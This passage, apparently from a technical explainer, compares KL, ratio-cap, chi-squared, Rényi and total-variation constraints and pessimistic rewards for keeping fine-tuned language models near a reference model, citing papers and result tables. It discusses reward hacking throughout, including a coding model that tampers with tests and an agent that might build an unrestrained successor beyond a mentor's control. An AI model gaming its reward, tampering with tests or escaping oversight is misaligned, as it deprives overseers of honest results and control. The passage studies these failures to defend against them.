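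Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little because of idiosyncratic differences in their training. If each round has a 20 percent chance of accepting a response, ten rounds end without an answer 11 percent of the time. If the chance is only 1 percent, that figure rises to 90 percent.

### Other ways to defer to a mentor

Related work applies the same caution without a KL penalty. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) also keeps a set of hypotheses that very probably contains the truth, and uses it to bound the probability that an action causes harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies agents that ask a mentor for help when mistakes cannot be undone. It requires the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the planned running time grows.

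Ebtekar and Cohen use the fact behind the 2024 theorem as a protection. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards as low as $-L$ are possible. After a simple new event $E$, an open-minded agent cannot rule out that every later reward will be $-L$, just as the imitator could not rule out a sudden change in behaviour. It gives this possibility a probability of at least about $2^{-K(E)}$. If $L$ is large enough, this alone lowers the expected reward below a fixed threshold, and a mentor takes over. They prove that the agent never triggers $E$ before a mentor does if $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $C$ is a constant.

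Each extra bit of complexity that this guarantee covers doubles both the required $L$ and the limit on how many times the mentor may have to step in for safety. That limit stays finite however long the agent runs. The agent is not computable, and it avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, which the mentor might be unable to stop even after taking control of the original agent.

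## Would a different constraint do better?

Several constraints limit rare unsafe outputs to far lower rates than a KL budget allows, but they also depend only on probabilities, so they limit rare good outputs just as much. To compare them, suppose the reference model produces some output once in a million responses. A low limit on its rate after tuning protects users if the output is unsafe, but also suppresses the output if it is a discovery. With a KL budget of 10 nats, the event bound given earlier lets the rate rise to 76 percent.

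### A cap on the probability ratio

The simplest alternative is to cap the ratio of each output's probability after tuning to its probability before. A cap of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, limits a one-in-a-million output to a probability of 2.2 percent. No log ratio can then exceed 10, so every policy that meets this cap is also within a KL budget of 10 nats.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation, a method that obeys such a cap. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the danger with a system that is told to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser ranks the reference model's outputs by proxy reward and samples from the top share $q$, keeping their original proportions. This is the filtered model, where the check is whether an output scores in the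 top $q$. Each output that passes becomes $1/q$ times as probable, so a cap of $e^{10}$ means keeping the top 0.0045 percent.

The cap also limits costs that nobody has measured. If $c(y)$ is any cost that is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c].$$

MIRI notes that a quantiliser that keeps the top tenth has at most ten times the expected loss of the original distribution. If one response in a million from the original distribution is a disaster that loses 1,000 points, the expected loss is at most 22 points under the cap of $e^{10}$, but can reach 760 under a KL budget of 10 nats.

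The quantiliser treats everything above its threshold alike. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee. Suppose the proxy misses some costs, and all we know is that they average at most $k$ under the reference model. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on the output whose probability has risen by the largest factor, and the expected loss is $k$ times that factor. Once one output has reached the cap on this factor, raising other high-scoring outputs to the cap doesn't make the worst case any worse, so the best policy raises them all by the same factor.

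The cap also limits improvement. With a cap of $e^{10}$, the policy can give a one-in-a-million answer at most 2.2 percent of the time, however good it is, and a one-in-a-billion answer almost never. This matters less when quality is spread over many responses. If rewards are normally distributed, the quantiliser raises the average by 4.14 standard deviations, against 4.47 for the best policy within 10 nats of KL. A KL budget would need 8.6 nats to match the quantiliser's gain, and that still allows an unsafe rate of 67 percent.

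The guarantee holds only if the proxy's errors are all in one direction. Suppose the proxy underrates 90 percent of the reference model's outputs by 100 points and overrates the top-scoring 10 percent by 900. The errors average to zero across the reference model's outputs, but a quantiliser that keeps only the top tenth produces outputs that are all overrated by 900 points. Carey proves that if errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

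Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple games with altered rewards, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. They beat reinforcement learning trained on the proxy in all three. Compared with plain imitation, keeping the top 1 percent of demonstrations clearly helped a simulated hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at pinball. Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

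Best-of-n sampling has provided a much larger test of a ratio cap on language models. The chance that a response appears anywhere among $n$ draws is at most $n$ times its probability, so choosing one of those draws can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely. Gao and colleagues raised $n$ to 60,000 and still saw true quality fall. A cap keeps very rare outputs rare, but it does little to limit errors that are already common. If 1 percent of a coding model's responses tamper with the tests, a cap of 100 would allow all of its responses to do so.

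### Charging for the ratio itself

The chi-squared divergence works less abruptly. It is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]-1.$$

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio. Each time the policy gives an output that has become 22,000 times more probable, that output counts as 10 in the first average and 22,000 in the second. For an unsafe set with reference probability $a$, merging outputs into "safe" and "unsafe" gives

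$$\mu \;\le\; a + \sqrt{a(1-a)\,\chi^2}.$$

A chi-squared divergence of 1 allows the probability of a one-in-a-million output to rise to only about one in a thousand, whereas 1 nat of KL allows it to reach 9.5 percent. Making that output certain takes a chi-squared divergence of a million.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect this divergence to a definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. In one of their examples, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. The optimised cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so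 motorway traffic speeds up while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

Let $\Delta$ be the gain in proxy reward and $\Delta^*$ the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy, and let $c$ be their correlation there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta^* \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\Big(\Delta - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The standardised proxy can be written as $c$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times an error uncorrelated with that reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a quantity with a standard deviation of 1 can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and applying this to the error gives the bound.

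The bound needs no assumption about which outputs the proxy overrates, but it guarantees an improvement only for fairly small movements. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and proxy rewards are normally distributed. Keeping the top tenth of responses raises the proxy by 1.75 standard deviations and gives a chi-squared divergence of 9. The bound then subtracts 1.8 from the 1.75 gain, so it already permits a slight loss in true reward.

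### Comparing states instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares the policies' action probabilities in each situation, or state, while theirs compares how often each policy reaches each state and what it does there. In their example, a controller gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step is close to the base policy by the usual measure, but the small reductions add up and the patient's glucose goes far outside the healthy range.

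They prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their action penalty is a discounted average over steps, which can stay small during a long run. By the chain rule, a limit on the total KL of the run also limits how far the states can shift. But it penalizes a new sequence of actions that leads to familiar states, which a comparison of states alone would permit. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, comparing actions is the same as comparing states, but the two differ for agents that act over many steps.

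The table shows the true reward in five tests, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. In the chatbot test, a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
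| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |

On glucose, nearly all of the gain came from comparing states rather than from the choice of divergence. Chi-squared helped substantially only in the gridworld, a toy task about watering tomatoes. For the chatbot, chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 was smaller than the 0.27 spread between KL runs. Each figure also uses the penalty coefficient that gave the highest true reward, which a trainer could not normally measure, though chi-squared did well over a wider range of coefficients. Comparing states is also difficult in practice because nobody can calculate state frequencies directly. The team trained a second network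 to distinguish the two policies' states and estimated the divergence from its output.

### Why DPO's KL term is too weak

DPO can drift towards responses that its data barely cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is the wrong measure of this risk. Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on a policy's responses is at most $0.1\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a similar bound, because the policy can still make a few responses with large errors far more likely than the reference model does.

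Their method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss. If $\rho$ is the ratio of policy probability to reference probability, DPO uses $\log\rho$, and χPO uses

$$\phi(\rho) = \rho + \log\rho.$$

The new term corresponds to a chi-squared penalty on top of the KL penalty. χPO has to keep the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can make a response's probability exactly zero, which breaks DPO's formula for recovering the reward from the policy. χPO also clips the difference between the two responses' implied rewards.

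The mixed penalty limits rare outputs much more than the KL penalty does. Suppose a one-in-a-million unsafe output has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The ideal policy under the KL penalty produces the unsafe output 2.2 percent of the time. Under the mixed penalty, $\rho + \log\rho$ must equal about 11, so $\rho$ is 8.8, and the output appears about nine times in a million. An equally rare good answer with the same reward would also become only 8.8 times as likely. Producing that answer half the time would require a $\beta$ of 0.07 with the KL penalty and 0.000002 with the mixed penalty.

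Huang and colleagues prove that, with $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, the policy falls short of any chosen competitor by an amount proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}]}{n}},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the competitor. So χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. In an example they constructed, χPO's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, while DPO's shrinks only like $1/\log n$ whatever the value of $\beta$. But the constant in the guarantee grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, and the proof assumes that the compared responses came from the reference model.

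On summaries of Reddit posts, χPO mostly made training more forgiving. The table shows win rates in percent.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At their best settings, DPO and χPO performed within the margin of error of each other. With a small $\beta$, DPO collapsed but χPO did not. Part of that difference is expected, because the same $\beta$ is a much tighter constraint in χPO.

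### Rényi divergence and heavy tails

KL, chi-squared and the ratio cap all belong to one family. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{\alpha}\Big].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1, equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha = 2$, and approaches the log of the largest probability ratio as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. All three are in nats, so we can compare them directly on a one-in-a-million output.

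| Divergence | Highest rate with a 10-nat budget | Nats needed to produce it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| KL (order 1) | 76% | 6.2 |
| Order 2 (chi-squared) | 15% | 12.4 |
| Order 4 | 5.7% | 12.9 |
| Ratio cap (infinite order) | 2.2% | 13.1 |

If a policy produces the output every time, its divergence is 13.8 nats at every order. KL is lower for a policy that produces a rare output only some of the time, and higher orders mainly remove that reduction.

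That discount is what makes the heavy-tail theorem possible. In the earlier example, where the chance of a reward above $t$ was $1/t^2$, a policy could add 20 to its average reward with less and less KL as the threshold rose from a thousand to a billion. The chi-squared divergence of those three policies is 100 each time. More generally, Hölder's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \;\le\; e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha/\alpha}\;\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|r|^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

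If the last factor is finite, limiting the divergence also limits the average reward. For this tail, the factor is finite for any order above 2. With order 4 and a budget of 1 nat, the average reward cannot exceed 4.8. The reference model's average is 2, and under KL the average has no upper limit. Order 2 gives no such bound because the reward's variance is infinite.

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for a class of somewhat lighter tails, in which the chance of a reward above $t$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$, up to scaling. When $\theta$ is below 1, such a tail can still be heavy enough to defeat the KL penalty. For a divergence of any order above 1, the gain in reward grows no faster than the divergence to the power $1/\theta$, plus constants. These constants do not vanish when the divergence does, so the theorem rules out infinite gains but doesn't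 show that a small divergence keeps the gain small. The bound also applies only to the proxy reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

They also derive the best policy within a Rényi budget. It gives each response a weight of

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big(r(y)-t\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

if its reward exceeds a threshold $t$, and zero otherwise. The weight grows as a power of the reward instead of exponentially. As $\alpha$ increases, the power approaches zero, every response above the threshold gets the same factor, and the policy becomes a quantiliser.

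They also repeated the two earlier cases of over-optimisation under KL, the power-transformed rewards and the token-string attack, using Rényi penalties instead. With the transformed rewards, they trained for up to 1,500 steps and scored the policy every 10 steps on 128 unseen prompts. For penalties of every whole-number order from 2 to 10, the stronger reward model's score typically rose and then levelled off instead of collapsing. They found the same contrast with KL when they added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards. In the attack, which used 5,000 prompts and eight attempts at each, the separate reward model's score levelled off with penalties of order 2 and 4.

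This is encouraging, but the comparison is biased towards the higher orders. For the same policy, Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so with $\beta$ fixed at 1, raising the order also strengthens the penalty. The experiments do not show whether a larger KL coefficient would have prevented the collapse as well.

### Total variation

Some other distances are worse than KL. One is total variation, the largest change in any event's probability. Limiting it to 10 percentage points still lets a one-in-a-million output rise to about 10 percent, and an output that the reference model could never produce can rise just as far.

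Cohen and colleagues prove that when a policy maximises reward within a total variation limit, only the actions that maximise reward become more probable. This holds even if the reference model is a perfect copy of people we trust. Moving a given amount of probability counts the same against the limit wherever it goes, so the policy moves as much as it can to the highest-scoring action. In the four-response example, suppose D has a reward of 1, B has 0.999, and A and C have 0. With a limit of 0.35, D rises from 5 to 40 percent and B gains nothing. Under a KL penalty, B's probability would grow by almost the same factor as D's.

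The theorem is worrying only if the highest-scoring action is harmful, which is the case Cohen and colleagues have in mind. Of these constraints, total variation leaves the most room for novelty, because it adds no extra penalty for rare answers.

### Correcting the reward instead

Another approach keeps the KL penalty and lowers the reward wherever the reward model is unsure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward of each response as a probability distribution instead of a single number. An imagined adversary may make that distribution worse, but pays $\beta$ for each nat of KL by which it departs from the original. The worst case is an effective reward of

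$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

which for a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ is $m - s^2/(2\beta)$.

The formula covers three existing rules for combining several reward models. It gives their average score when $\beta$ is very large, their lowest score when $\beta$ is very small, and roughly the average minus a multiple of the variance in between. The variance rule can subtract too much. If eight of ten reward models score a response 1, two score it 0, and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact formula gives 0.16, but the variance rule gives −0.09, which is lower than any model's score.

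The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty leads to the opposite correction. Averaging the likelihood $e^{r/\beta}$ over an uncertain reward gives an effective reward of $m + s^2/(2\beta)$, which rises with uncertainty. Bayes' rule alone therefore doesn't justify pessimism, which depends on wanting protection against error.

How well pessimism handles a one-in-a-million unsafe output depends on how uncertain the output's reward estimate is. Suppose its expected reward is 1 higher than everything else's, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the uncertainty is $s = 0.5$, the effective reward is negative, and the output becomes about twelve times rarer. If $s = 0.1$, its rate still rises to 1.3 percent. The benefit is that the policy remains free to adopt a rare answer whose reward estimate has little uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and they stress that the uncertainty estimates must be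 well calibrated. Estimating the variance from five reward models typically gives an error of about 71 percent, and models trained on similar data can share the same errors.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two types of reward hacking caused by chance errors in the preference data. In the first, a poor response that appears in few comparisons may win by luck, and the policy learns to give it. In the second, a good response may lose by luck, and the policy unlearns something the original model did well. They construct problems with three possible responses in which DPO, χPO and several related methods make each mistake with at least about 10 percent probability, however large the dataset. In the first problem, the data cover the best response well, and the best available policy is close to the original model. χPO's failure there does not contradict its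 guarantee, because the compared responses did not come from the reference model.

Their remedy, POWER-DL, has two parts. One trains the policy against the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons, with a bonus for varied output in place of the divergence penalty. This prevents the first mistake in their example but not the second. The other part gradually adjusts the preference labels so that rarely compared pairs stop affecting the policy. Unlike a KL penalty, which restrains the policy wherever it moves, this method restrains it only where data are scarce, so the policy can learn well-supported answers far from the reference model.

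They tested it on 8-billion-parameter Llama models with about 7,000 or 61,000 comparisons. The table shows percentage win rates against GPT-4-Turbo, adjusted for response length.

| Source of compared responses | Original model | DPO | χPO | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data, smaller set | 8.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| Existing data, larger set | 4.8 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 27.0 |
| Original model, smaller set | 33.4 | 40.9 | 42.1 | 47.2 |
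| Original model, larger set | 33.4 | 44.2 | 44.3 | 49.0 |

χPO did much worse than DPO on existing data and slightly better on data from the original model, which is where its guarantee applies. POWER-DL did best throughout. But these benchmarks measure helpfulness, and POWER-DL's objective has no term for the distance from the reference model. It therefore guarantees nothing about a one-in-a-million unsafe output that never appears in the comparisons.

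### What KL still does better

KL allows larger ordinary changes in style than order 2 or the ratio cap. Suppose a response contains 1,000 choices between two equally likely wordings, and tuning favors one wording at each choice. With a budget of 10 nats, KL allows the preferred wording to rise from 50 to 57 percent at each choice, and order 2 allows 55 percent. The ratio cap allows only 50.5 percent, because it must also hold for a response that uses the preferred wording every time. A cap loose enough to allow a noticeable change of style across a long response would no longer protect against a one-in-a-million output.

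KL is also easier to measure, because a few rare outputs can dominate an average of ratios much more than an average of their logarithms. In the heavy-tail example with a threshold of a million, the rare hacks account for nearly all of the policy's chi-squared divergence of 100. A sample of 10,000 responses will likely contain no hacks, and the trainer would then estimate a divergence close to zero. The stricter chi-squared penalty therefore has no effect on training until a hack is sampled.

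The evidence for the replacements also comes from much smaller systems than GPT-3, which OpenAI tuned with the KL penalty in 2022. The largest models in these tests of chi-squared and pessimistic methods had 8 billion parameters, and those in the Rényi experiments had under 2 billion. Apart from best-of-n sampling, the tests of quantilisation used simple games. None of the experiments measured how often a model produced an unsafe output as rare as one in a million, so only the mathematics supports the advantage of the stricter constraints on that test.
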